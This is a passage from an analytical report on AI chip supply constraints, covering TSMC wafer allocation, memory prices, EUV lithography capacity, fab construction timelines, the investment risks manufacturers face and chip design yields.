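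Most of AI's gain at TSMC also seems to have come from growth rather than from phone companies losing capacity. Phone chips brought in 21 percent of TSMC's revenue in that quarter, down from 30 percent a year earlier, according to Dünya's *TSMC kârda rekor kırdı*. But total revenue rose 41 percent to $46.7 billion, as Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports. Phone revenue therefore hardly changed, slipping from about $9.9 billion to $9.8 billion, while revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose from about $19 billion to $32 billion. Higher wafer prices may hide some fall in the number of phone wafers.

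For memory, more of the extra money is going into prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that large cloud companies will raise capital spending by 50 percent in 2027, while the share going to DRAM and NAND flash, the memory used for storage, rises from 47 to 68 percent. Spending on memory would then more than double, and spending on everything else would fall by about 9 percent. That fall is hard to reconcile with plans to buy many more accelerators, unless TrendForce counts the HBM inside them as memory. Even if it does, much of the larger budget would go to higher prices per gigabit.

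### Why AI companies cannot take the rest at once

IDC estimates that multiyear contracts and AI orders already commit about half of memory makers' capacity. Some of these agreements reserve memory for AI, while others protect supply to other buyers for a time. Memory makers are delivering the volumes they agreed with PC makers for 2026, but PC supply may shrink in 2027 as they move production to servers, according to TrendForce research reported in 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*. If so, the PC contracts will have delayed the shift by about a year.

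TSMC also does not sell every wafer to the highest bidder. According to CNAS, it reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even if they pay less. Patel says TSMC would rather make Graviton, Amazon's ordinary server processor, than Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, because it expects demand for Graviton to be more stable. He also says that when Google asked for more TPU capacity, TSMC offered perhaps 5 to 10 percent more for 2026.

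Chiam and colleagues say that AI customers have clear priority over consumer electronics at TSMC. Both accounts could be true if TSMC gives AI most of its new capacity but lets steady customers keep most of what they already have, which would also explain why its phone revenue has held up. TSMC's prices fit this explanation too. TechNode reported plans to raise N3 prices by up to 15 percent in the second half of 2026, a small increase compared with the rise in memory prices. AI companies may be willing to pay far more for N3 wafers, but TSMC does not sell them to the highest bidder.

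A third obstacle is that chip designers develop each chip for a particular process. Rubin needs N3, so it can't use N2 wafers that a phone company gives up. A phone company that loses N3 wafers has to sell an older chip for longer or design a new one for N2. Apple was already moving to N2, which frees N3 wafers for AI without anyone having to outbid Apple. Patel says N2 suits only mobile chips for now, although Chiam and colleagues list AMD's MI400 as an accelerator that will use it for its main dies.

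Some capacity can be moved between nodes. CNAS reports that Nvidia redirected TSMC capacity from the H200 to Rubin when H200 sales to China stalled in March 2026, even though the H200 belongs to the 5-nanometre family and Rubin uses a different node. It is unclear how much of this was logic capacity rather than packaging capacity.

### How many years of growth are left

Patel said in March that phones and PCs had no more capacity to give. This seems too strong, since his own firm expected AI's share of N3 to rise from 60 to 86 percent the following year. A simple calculation shows how long the remaining wafers could last. Suppose total wafer output stays fixed, AI starts with a share *s* of it, and AI needs *g* times as many wafers each year. It then runs out of wafers to take after

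years = ln(1 ÷ s) ÷ ln(g)

If each wafer gave a constant amount of compute, *g* would have to be 2.5 to keep output growing at its recent pace, but chips improve. Epoch AI puts AI's share of advanced logic wafers at about 11 percent for 2024 and 2025, and by its figures, world output of these wafers rose by about half between the two years. If the share was the same in both years, AI used about 1.5 times as many wafers in 2025 to add 2.7 times as much compute, so each wafer gave about 1.8 times as much. If that improvement continued every year, *g* would only need to be 1.4.

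| Wafers AI could take | Possible increase | Years if *g* = 2.5 | Years if *g* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3–5 nm logic, starting from 12% | 8.3 times | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| All N3, starting from 60% | 1.7 times | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| N3 up to 86%, starting from 60% | 1.4 times | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The figures for all advanced logic are too high, because they start from AI's share in 2025 and the newest accelerators cannot use 5-nanometre wafers. For chips like Rubin, reallocation would allow between five months and a year and a half of growth. Even if memory makers converted all consumer DRAM production to HBM, HBM supply would only double. That would cover about nine months of growth if HBM needs grew 2.5-fold a year, or about a year if they doubled, as the value of the HBM market roughly did in 2025.

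In practice, TSMC is adding N3 capacity, so AI companies will take longer to use up the capacity that now goes to phones and computers. A sudden jump in demand would shorten that time. If AI companies wanted four times as many N3 wafers at once, getting every N3 wafer in the world would give them only 1.7 times as many as they get now. After that, their supply could grow only as fast as N3 capacity.

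## Building new fabs, and the machines that go in them

TSMC can get slightly more N3 wafers from its existing fabs within months. A larger increase requires more machines, which take over a year to obtain and bring into production. TSMC also has yet to build most of the cleanroom space for them. If all chipmakers expand at once, ASML and other equipment makers have to expand too.

### More wafers from existing fabs

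TSMC was already running N3 near or above its planned capacity by early 2026, so it had little room to get more from its existing lines. It is now refitting 5-nanometre equipment in Taiwan for N3, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026). This leaves fewer 5-nanometre wafers, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips still need. ASML told investors in July that its customers were also adding capacity at the 5- and 4-nanometre nodes to make chips for AI products, according to the transcript in Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The conversion therefore helps Rubin and Google's TPUs partly by taking capacity from other AI chips.

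Chipmakers can also pay ASML to speed up the machines they already own. ASML's revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). That was €400 million more than ASML had forecast, mainly because customers bought more upgrades. Upgrades need no extra floor space, so spending on them adds capacity faster than spending on any other part of a fab's expansion.

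ASML (2026) raised the speed of its current EUV model only from 220 to 230 wafers an hour, or less than 5 percent. A fab's output also depends on its other equipment (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026), so a faster EUV machine may just leave wafers waiting at the next step.

### Filling a finished cleanroom

An EUV machine takes more than a year to arrive after a chipmaker orders it, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. ASML used to need about 22 weeks of that time to build and test the machine, and is trying to cut this to 15 or 16. It then takes the machine apart, flies it to the fab, reassembles it and tests it again, which Patel says takes many months.

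TSMC's second fab in Arizona shows roughly how long it takes to equip a whole building. TSMC had finished construction by April 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. In October it was still installing machines and expected volume production to start in the third quarter of 2027, according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). Volume production would therefore start at least 15 months after the building was finished.

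An EUV machine costs $200 million according to KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, and $300–400 million according to Patel. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML took in $4.59 billion for 17 of them in the third quarter, which works out to about $270 million each.

A chipmaker that pays more might get its machines sooner, but another chipmaker would then get its own later. ASML doesn't simply sell to the highest bidder. It asks for down payments large enough to hurt customers who cancel, and has held off on accepting orders for 2029 and 2030 so that early customers don't take everything. It has also agreed on higher prices with its main customers, which will start to affect its revenue in 2027 and have their full effect from 2028.

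TSMC has little finished cleanroom space left. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues wrote that this was why TSMC could not simply add N3 capacity, and they expected the company to fall short of demand for another two years.

### How long a fab takes

Published construction times for fabs range from about two to five years. The reasoning behind GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth, uses about two years. CNAS gives two to four years and "sometimes longer", while the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, gives three to five. Patel and TechSoda both say two to three.

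These figures differ partly because a fab can count as built when the building is finished, when it ships its first wafers or when it reaches full output. If the building takes two years and equipping it takes as long as it did in Arizona, the first wafers ship after a little more than three years, and full output comes later. Two years is therefore a reasonable figure for the building alone, and three to five years for the time from the decision to build until the fab adds substantially to supply.

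TSMC sometimes appears to be much faster. In April 2026 it said it was adding N3 lines in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, that would start production in the first half of 2027, 9 to 14 months later. In October it announced another N3 fab there that would start production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. TSMC had probably prepared the sites, and may have started building, before it announced the plans. So how fast supply responds to a jump in demand depends partly on what manufacturers had begun before the jump.

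CNAS reports that TSMC plans to invest $165 billion in Arizona, where it has one working fab and plans five more. If the sum covers all six, each costs about $27 billion. Extra money can pay for more building crews and for machines ordered before the cleanroom is ready. It can also pay for empty buildings put up before demand rises, which would cut the later response time to little more than a year. But after demand jumps, TSMC still has to finish the cleanroom, then install the machines, then test the process. Customers have already booked all the output of the fourth Arizona fab, though CNAS reports that TSMC had not broken ground on it by May 2026. Those orders help justify building the fab but don't speed up construction much.

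### How many EUV machines AI chips need

To make an N3 wafer, TSMC prints about 70 patterned layers, of which about 20 need EUV. Each of these takes one pass through an EUV machine. The 55,000 N3 wafers in a gigawatt of Rubin chips therefore need 1.1 million passes, and Patel estimates that the memory and other chips bring the total to about 2 million. He assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and works 90 percent of the time. The number of machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips every year is then

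machines = 2,000,000 ÷ (75 × 0.9 × 8,760) ≈ 3.4

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. At $270 million each, the machines cost about $0.9 billion, while the gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about $50 billion. If ASML doubled its price, the gigawatt would cost at most 2 percent more, and less in practice because the machines last for many years. AI companies could easily afford to pay more for EUV, just as they could for wafers.

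The number of machines needed depends heavily on their assumed speed. ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure, and at that speed a gigawatt would need only 1.1 machines. Fabs rarely reach the rated speed, and many installed machines are older and slower, so the right figure is probably in between. Patel says he leaves out improvements in speed for simplicity, but chipmakers are also using EUV for more layers, which raises the number of passes per wafer.

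### Whether ASML can make enough of them

ASML has raised its plans several times. Earlier in 2026 it expected to build at least 60 EUV machines that year and at least 80 in the next phase (Jacobs, 2026, *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year*). By October it expected to build 65 in 2026 and 30 percent more in 2027, and was studying another 30 percent increase for 2028. The last column of the table adds these machines to the roughly 275 that chipmakers had at the start of 2026 (the middle of Patel's estimate) and ignores retirements.

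| Year | EUV machines shipped or planned | Machines installed by year end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | about 275 |
| 2026 | 65 | about 340 |
| 2027 | 85 | about 425 |
| 2028 | 110 | about 535 |

The number of installed machines would grow about 25 percent a year, nearly doubling in three years. Capacity would grow somewhat faster, because new machines are faster than old ones. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated in July that if the company shipped 30 percent more machines in 2027 than in 2026, they would add about 45 percent more wafer capacity than the 2026 machines. The next model, which arrives in small numbers in 2027, handles 260 wafers an hour.

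In July, ASML's managers said that planned capacity was enough to meet demand, which was still changing. By October they said output would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028. According to KSL, they are now considering perhaps a dozen more machines for 2028.

ASML has found extra capacity in its existing cleanrooms by shortening tests and converting research space to production. Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand* reports that in November 2022 ASML planned for a capacity of 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026. That is about twice what it shipped in 2025, so it also had room to grow. But ASML may not be able to keep raising output this quickly, because once its existing cleanrooms are full it has to build new ones, and the first phase of its new site in Eindhoven doesn't open until 2029.

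ASML depends on suppliers that are hard to expand. Its subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, and the German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors that focus the light. Patel estimates that each machine needs about 18 mirrors, so going from 65 machines a year to 110 would require Zeiss to make about 1,980 mirrors a year instead of 1,170. He says that few people have the skills for this work and that firms cannot quickly train more. Jacobs notes that one missing part can delay a whole machine. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that its suppliers, including Zeiss, were not limiting output. Fouquet may well be right about 110 machines a year, while Patel is thinking of several hundred.

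In March 2026 Patel predicted that even if ASML expanded aggressively, it would make only a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. ASML now hopes to reach that rate in 2028. Its output has turned out to respond to demand more than he expected.

### Whether EUV becomes the tightest limit

Patel expects EUV to become the tightest limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029. He argues that AI companies want more gigawatts than the world's EUV machines can support. By 2030, Sam Altman of OpenAI wants to add 52 gigawatts a year, Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about as much, and Elon Musk wants 100. The total is about 256 gigawatts a year.

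If ASML kept shipping 110 machines a year after 2028, chipmakers would have about 755 by the end of 2030. The number of gigawatts these could support depends on their speed:

| Wafers per hour | Machines per gigawatt a year | Gigawatts a year if all EUV went to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 75 (Patel's assumption) | 3.4 | about 220 |
| 150 | 1.7 | about 450 |
| 230 (ASML's rating) | 1.1 | about 680 |

At Patel's speed, EUV capacity would fall short of what the companies want even if phone chip production stopped, but at twice that speed there would be enough.

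AI companies also probably could not pay for this many gigawatts. At $50 billion each, 220 gigawatts would cost $11 trillion a year. CNAS puts the 2026 capital spending plans of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at almost $700 billion. If that grew by 50 percent a year, the rate TrendForce forecasts for large cloud companies in 2027, it would reach about $3.5 trillion in 2030. This would buy about 70 gigawatts, or a third of what the machines could support at Patel's speed. EUV would then be the tightest limit only if phones, ordinary computers and other uses kept more than two thirds of the capacity. If demand jumped to four times that level, it would require about 280 gigawatts, which is more than the machines could support at Patel's speed but less than they could support at twice that speed.

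ASML could still be short of machines in 2027 and 2028, because chipmakers want them for new fabs and cannot take them from existing lines without losing output. But machines aren't necessarily the tightest limit, because they produce nothing until chipmakers have cleanrooms to put them in. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, complained in June that TSMC could not get enough equipment, but the company said in July that it did not expect equipment to hold back its expansion. TSMC is ASML's largest customer, so smaller chipmakers may feel the shortage more.

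If EUV capacity ran out, AI companies could use 7-nanometre chips, which fabs can make with older deep-ultraviolet machines. Patel thinks they might do this if compute became valuable enough. He expects performance to drop a lot, because spreading a model over more and weaker chips means moving more data between them, which is much slower than moving it within a chip.

### Why packaging expanded faster

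CoWoS packaging was the main shortage in 2023. TSMC then increased CoWoS capacity nearly fivefold in two years, and in March 2026 Chiam and colleagues described it as "tight but easing".

TSMC could expand CoWoS packaging quickly partly because it started from a small base. It added roughly 55,000 wafers a month of CoWoS capacity between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, but to multiply its N3 capacity by five from the 2026 level, it would have to add about 670,000 wafers a month. Packaging is also much simpler than making the processors. The wiring that joins the dies is coarser than the circuits inside them, so a packaging plant needs no EUV machines and has far fewer steps to get right.

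Chip designers could also turn to companies other than TSMC. Nvidia, for example, used Amkor to package H200s meant for China. Intel sells its own packaging technology, EMIB, which Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs are starting to use. Samsung and Intel can also make advanced logic chips, but they trail TSMC in technology, and a designer would have to adapt its chip to their process.

Despite the easing, CoWoS was still in short supply that September. Packages are also getting larger. According to 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, TSMC's largest CoWoS packages in production cover 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and TSMC plans a version for 2028 that covers 14 times that area, with room for up to 20 HBM stacks. Each of the new packages will take up about two and a half times as much of a wafer, so TSMC has to keep expanding CoWoS capacity just to make the same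 number of packages.

### Current plans and dates

TSMC has nearly 20 fabs under construction, according to 周, with 13 due to open in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. Its latest dates for N3 and for the third Arizona fab are:

| Site | Start of production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, new N3 lines | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab (N3) | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional N3 fab | first half of 2028 |
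| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab (N3) | 2028 |
| Arizona, third fab | 2028 at the earliest |

TSMC also expects to more than double its N2 capacity in 2027, and has sent a team to Texas to look at sites. In October it kept its 2026 capital spending budget at $60–64 billion while raising its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44 percent (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). It has said only that it will spend more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years.

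Samsung and Intel could take some of the demand that TSMC cannot meet. Samsung has won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, which TSMC will also make, and has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. Intel plans to introduce its 14A process in 2028, using ASML's newest and most precise EUV machines. Samsung plans to use the same machines in volume production from 2028, starting with memory chips.

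Memory makers cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money, and are now trying to catch up. ASML expects its machine sales to them to rise about 75 percent in 2026. ASML says these companies plan several very large fabs, which will open in phases over the coming years.

Manufacturers' forecasts of when the shortages will end vary widely. In April 2026 Wei said supply would not meet demand until 2027. By October, ASML's customers expected to fall short of demand until at least 2028, and CNAS reports that TSMC's N2 capacity is booked through 2028. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects memory supply to remain well short of demand "for the foreseeable future". Kwak Noh-jung, who runs SK Hynix, has said the shortage could last until 2030.

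Memory makers gain from such forecasts, because customers who fear a long shortage are more willing to sign long contracts at high prices. But Kwak's date fits the time it takes to build a fab. If a memory maker decided in 2026 to build a new fab and took three or four years to bring it into full production, the extra memory would arrive in 2029 or 2030.

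## Why manufacturers build less than buyers would pay for

The years it takes to build a fab explain why supply responds late to a jump in demand, but not why TSMC and the memory makers started so few new fabs in 2023, when spending on AI chips quadrupled within nine months. A manufacturer has to pay for a fab long before it knows whether anyone will want the chips. If it fears that demand will vanish, it may build less than today's buyers would pay for, and output then depends on how much of its own capital it is willing to risk.

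### What manufacturers have spent

The *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives TSMC's capital expenditure (capex) for 2024 and 2025, and three- and five-year totals from which the earlier figures can be calculated. The 2026 budget comes from the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

| Year | TSMC's capex |
|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 | about $33 billion a year |
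| 2023 | about $30 billion |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion |
| 2026 (budget) | $60–64 billion |

The AI build-out began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, as Chiam and colleagues point out. The main memory makers also spent less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, according to CNAS.

Spending has since risen quickly, though not much faster than sales. TSMC's capex was about 33 percent of its revenue in 2024 and 34 percent in 2025. If revenue grows 44 percent in 2026, as the company forecasts, the midpoint of its capex budget will be about 35 percent of revenue. Some of the increase buys no extra capacity. When TSMC raised the budget in July, its chief executive, C. C. Wei, gave rising demand as the first reason and higher equipment prices as the second. Each unit of capacity also costs substantially more at N2 than at N3. TSMC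 may not spend the whole budget in 2026. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, according to Market Business News, so it would need to spend $19.4 billion in the last quarter to reach the bottom of its budget range, compared with $13.8 billion in the third.

The memory maker Micron's capital expenditure was $27.4 billion in its fiscal year to early September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). It plans to nearly double that in the next fiscal year, spending about $25 billion in the first half and more in the second.

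CNAS blames manufacturers' caution for the 2026 shortage, but low spending in 2023 and 2024 has other explanations. Memory makers were losing money, and TSMC's N3 lines still had idle capacity in early 2025. TSMC also underestimated its growth. In January 2026 it still expected revenue to rise by close to 30 percent that year, not 44 percent. A company that underestimates its growth this much can build too little even if it is not especially averse to risk.

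### Why a profitable fab can still be a bad bet

Suppose a fab costs $25 billion. If AI demand lasts, it earns $40 billion over its life, and if demand vanishes, it earns only $10 billion from other customers (both in today's money). The manufacturer therefore gains $15 billion or loses $15 billion. If *p* is the probability that demand lasts, *G* the gain and *L* the loss, building pays on average when

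p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L ÷ (G + L)

Here the manufacturer should build only if it thinks demand is more likely than not to last. If it puts the probability at 40 percent, its expected loss from building is $3 billion.

Whether a manufacturer should build another fab depends on how likely demand is to fill both that fab and all the others under construction. TSMC is building about 20 fabs at once, compared with its usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, could be confident that AI demand will keep growing and still doubt that it will fill another fab on top of those.

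### Past busts and unreliable orders

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, carmakers expected a slump and cancelled their chip orders. By the time the economy recovered, chipmakers had given that capacity to other customers. Cars worth tens of thousands of dollars sat unfinished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars. CNAS cites an estimate that the industry lost $210 billion of revenue in 2021. Chip buyers then placed duplicate orders, and the chipmakers that expanded to meet them suffered heavy losses.

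Memory makers have been through many cycles of boom and bust. High prices lead several companies to build fabs at the same time, and when the fabs open, the industry often has too many. The busts bankrupted one company after another. The industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and has three main ones today. Their managers have seen competitors fail after expanding for a boom that ended early.

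When an analyst asked Wei in January 2026 about fears of an AI bubble, Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real, and that investing carelessly would be a disaster for TSMC. He had spent three or four months questioning his customers and the cloud companies that buy from them. He was satisfied after the cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses and he checked that they could afford their plans.

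By July he was more confident, but he still said that customers' forecasts were not the truth when taken together, even though he believed each customer was telling the truth. For example, if two chip designers each expect to win 60 percent of the same data-centre orders, their forecasts add up to 120 percent of those orders. TSMC therefore checks the progress of its customers' data centres so that its chips won't end up in storage.

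These checks can catch double ordering, but they can't show whether cloud companies will still want as many chips in 2030. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the broker eToro, warned that chipmakers would quickly be affected if the biggest buyers slowed their spending, whether because of funding costs or slower model development at AI labs (The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026)).

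### Why high chip prices give TSMC little reason to build more

In the example, if a higher wafer price added $10 billion to the fab's earnings when demand lasts, the chance of lasting demand needed to justify building it would fall from 50 to 37.5 percent. But most of what buyers pay for AI compute goes to chip designers, memory makers and others rather than TSMC. Of the $50 billion that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs, only about $1.1 billion is for N3 wafers.

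TSMC could charge AI companies much more, because even a fivefold wafer price would raise the cost of a gigawatt of AI data center capacity by only about 9 percent. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that he would like to charge four or five times as much, but that his customers could not survive that. This is plausible for makers of phone chips but not for AI companies. His other reason, that TSMC wants customers to trust it, is more convincing. Customers plan their products around TSMC's processes years ahead, and sudden price rises would give them a reason to look elsewhere.

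Memory makers have let prices rise much further than TSMC has. Micron's gross margin reached 87 percent in the quarter ending in early September 2026, while TSMC's was 66.4 percent in the quarter ending at the close of that month. TSMC's capital spending is rising by about half in 2026, and Micron's will nearly double in its next fiscal year. This fits the idea that manufacturers build more when they keep more of the profit from a shortage, although memory makers are also making up for earlier cuts.

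Sequoia Capital's *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War* argues that TSMC gains little from building enough for peak demand. Nvidia wants as much capacity as possible because every missing wafer costs it sales, while TSMC wants just enough to serve Nvidia because TSMC bears the cost of idle fabs. Since TSMC has most of the bargaining power, Sequoia expected it to keep building less than customers asked for, including for its N2 process. Sequoia is a venture-capital firm, and the start-ups such firms back would benefit if manufacturers took on more of the risk. Its argument also rests on incentives rather than on evidence of how TSMC makes decisions. N2 did turn out to be scarce, but underestimating demand would have led to the same shortage.

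A variation on the fab example shows how a lack of competition can make waiting more profitable than building now. Suppose demand has a 60 percent chance of lasting, so building now gains $3 billion on average. If the manufacturer waits a year, it learns whether demand has lasted and avoids the loss if it hasn't. If demand has lasted, it builds late and gains, say, $12 billion instead of $15 billion. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 12 = $7.2 billion on average, more than the $3 billion from building now. But if rivals would take many of the sales in the meantime, so that a late fab gained only $4 billion, waiting would be worth $2.4 billion and the manufacturer would do better to build now.

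TSMC's customers cannot easily switch manufacturers. Wei says it takes them two or three years to design a product for a new process and another one or two to reach large volumes. In the short run, a shortage therefore mostly delays TSMC's sales rather than sending them to competitors. Over several years, the risk of losing sales is more serious, as Samsung and Intel win some AI orders. According to UDN, Wei said in October that he had no intention of leaving business to others.

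TSMC's announcements also let it delay construction. In July it added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei said this would pay for perhaps four or more additional fabs, but he gave no dates because the schedule would depend on the market.

### Whether buyers could pay for the fabs

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that fabs are cheap compared with what buyers already spend on AI hardware. Its authors are the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel, and a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about AI. They start from TSMC's capex of roughly $150 billion over five years. If that investment wears out over five years and Nvidia uses a fifth of TSMC's capacity, Nvidia's share of the cost is

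$150 billion ÷ 5 × 0.2 = $6 billion a year

From this, they estimate that Nvidia would make about $200 billion in revenue in 2025. They call the gap a "fab capex overhang" and conclude that Nvidia could subsidise whole new process nodes. They expect the same for most parts of a data centre, since buyers could offer suppliers margins high enough to pay off a new factory in a couple of good years.

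The $6 billion is an average based on past spending, and new fabs cost more, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. TSMC's entire 2026 capex budget is less than eight weeks of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at the latest rate, and about 9 percent of what the five largest American cloud companies planned to invest that year.

TSMC does not need the cash, however. In the second quarter of 2026, its operations brought in over 50 percent more cash than it spent on capex, and it held $110 billion in cash and marketable securities. Micron plans to return all its excess cash to shareholders, mainly by buying back shares. If buyers want these companies to build more, they have to agree to bear some of the loss if demand vanishes.

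In the original example, with a 40 percent chance that demand lasts, suppose that the extra wafers would bring a chip designer $100 billion in profit. The designer could promise to cover the manufacturer's loss. The results, in billions of dollars, would be:

| | Demand lasts | Demand vanishes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer without a guarantee | +15 | −15 | −3 |
| Manufacturer with its loss covered | +15 | 0 | +6 |
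| Chip designer that covers the loss | +100 | −15 | +31 |

Such guarantees leave both companies better off on average, so why they aren't more common is a puzzle. One likely reason is that each buyer would rather someone else paid, since a fab that Nvidia guaranteed might later serve AMD or Google. Another is that buyers are unsure about future demand too. A cloud company may be willing to pay double for chips this year but still refuse to promise any purchases for 2031. If so, production is partly limited by buyers' willingness to pay, because a fab needs many years of orders.

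### What buyers already guarantee

Memory buyers have gone furthest in committing to future purchases. Micron has signed 26 long-term "take-or-pay" agreements, under which customers must pay whether or not they take the memory, according to Wallstreetcn's *美光电话会* (2026). Some run until 2031. The contracted revenue still to come is about $150 billion, more than Micron's sales in its last fiscal year. Customers have committed $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits, to back their promises, up from $22 billion in June (The Business Times' *Micron’s AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells* (2026)). The deposits matter because a promise to pay is worth little if a slump in demand bankrupts the customer.

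The agreements seem to have changed what Micron builds. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, cited them when he raised the company's capital spending plans. But most of the increase is for construction, mainly to speed up work on cleanrooms that will be ready in late 2028 or later. (Micron expects the first wafers from other new sites in mid-2027, and a meaningful effect on the market a few quarters after that.) Even the longest agreements would cover only about three years of output from cleanrooms that open in late 2028, so Micron still bears the risk after that.

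Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers are larger, at $390 billion. More than half falls due in its next fiscal year, before any fab that a supplier starts now could open. That part secures output from fabs that already exist or are under construction, and can do little to pay for new ones.

Data-centre developers receive much stronger guarantees than chip manufacturers do. Sequoia Capital says they start building only after a large technology company has signed a 15- or 20-year lease, and they set the terms so that the lease alone repays the investment. A chip buyer would have to commit until the 2040s to give a fab a comparable guarantee.

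Government subsidies also raise the expected return on a new fab. In the example, a grant of a little over $3 billion would be enough to make the fab worth building. But governments usually subsidise fabs to bring them to their own country, where they may cost more to run. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later. Much of a subsidy may therefore pay for moving capacity rather than adding it.

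Finally, buyers can build fabs themselves. Elon Musk said in October 2026 that his companies would build and operate Terafab, an AI chip complex, and that TSMC might sublease part of it, according to The Business Times' *TSMC posts 6th straight quarter of record profit* (2026). Wei confirmed the talks. He says it takes about five years to choose a technology, test it, prepare capacity and reach large volumes, so a newcomer starting now would reach large volumes around 2031. Output could come sooner if TSMC moved into a building Musk had paid for, because TSMC would bring a working process and Musk would bear the risk of the building sitting empty.

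None of these arrangements can add much output in the first two years after demand jumps. If buyers had offered firm guarantees in 2023, the extra fabs would have begun to open in 2026 or 2027.

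## Chip design as a way to get more compute from each wafer

A fab that a company starts after demand jumps adds little output for about three years. Until then, chip designers can still get more out of the wafers that existing fabs produce. The yearly output of AI compute is the product of three numbers:

compute produced = wafers × good chips per wafer × operations per chip

Design can raise the last two while the number of wafers stays the same.

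A wafer is 300 millimetres across. The number of whole dies that fit on it is roughly

dies = π × 150² ÷ A − π × 300 ÷ √(2A)

where *A* is the area of a die in square millimetres and the second term allows for dies cut off at the edge. For a large AI die of 800 square millimetres, this gives about 64. Some of them will have manufacturing defects. Epoch AI notes that chip designers and TSMC do not disclose the share that work, but suppose defects fall at random, with an average of 0.1 per square centimetre. The chance that a die has none is then e^(−0.8), or 45 percent, so only about 29 of the 64 would be perfect.

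Spare processing blocks make many defective chips usable. NVIDIA (2022) explains that the full H100 die has 144 identical blocks, while one version uses 132 and another uses 114. Nvidia can therefore switch off a faulty block and still sell the chip.

### From architecture to volume production

Engineers first choose the architecture, which is how the die is divided between arithmetic, memory and connections, and simulate the result. They then describe the circuits in code and search it for errors, which is called verification. Next they turn the code into a layout of transistors and wires for a specific process node. They send the finished layout to the fab, a step called tape-out. The fab makes masks, the plates that carry the pattern of each layer, and prints the first sample wafers.

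TSMC's Wei estimates that a chip for a new process takes three to five years from the start of design to high-volume production. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has spoken of a design cycle of about 18 months, which may be realistic when engineers can reuse much of an earlier chip. The last steps also take months. When Nvidia launched Rubin in January 2026, its engineers already had the six chips back from the fab and were testing them, according to Wccftech. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils six next-gen Rubin chips for AI supercomputers* (2026) reported that the chips were not due out until the second half of the year.

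Designing a chip for the newest nodes costs very roughly several hundred million dollars, including tens of millions for the masks. At the latest rate, Nvidia's data-centre revenue would cover a $500 million design in less than half a day.

More engineers can work on separate parts of the chip at the same time, and more computers can speed up verification. After tape-out, extra money speeds up the work less. A fab can give sample wafers priority, but it still has to print every layer in turn, and a serious error in the samples can mean new masks and several more months. A rich company gains more by running several design teams in parallel, so that it launches a new chip every year even though each one takes three years or more. A chip started in response to a demand shock still arrives years later, a delay that Davidson's model also includes, so early gains have to come from designs already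 under way.

### Compute per wafer from the H100 to Rubin

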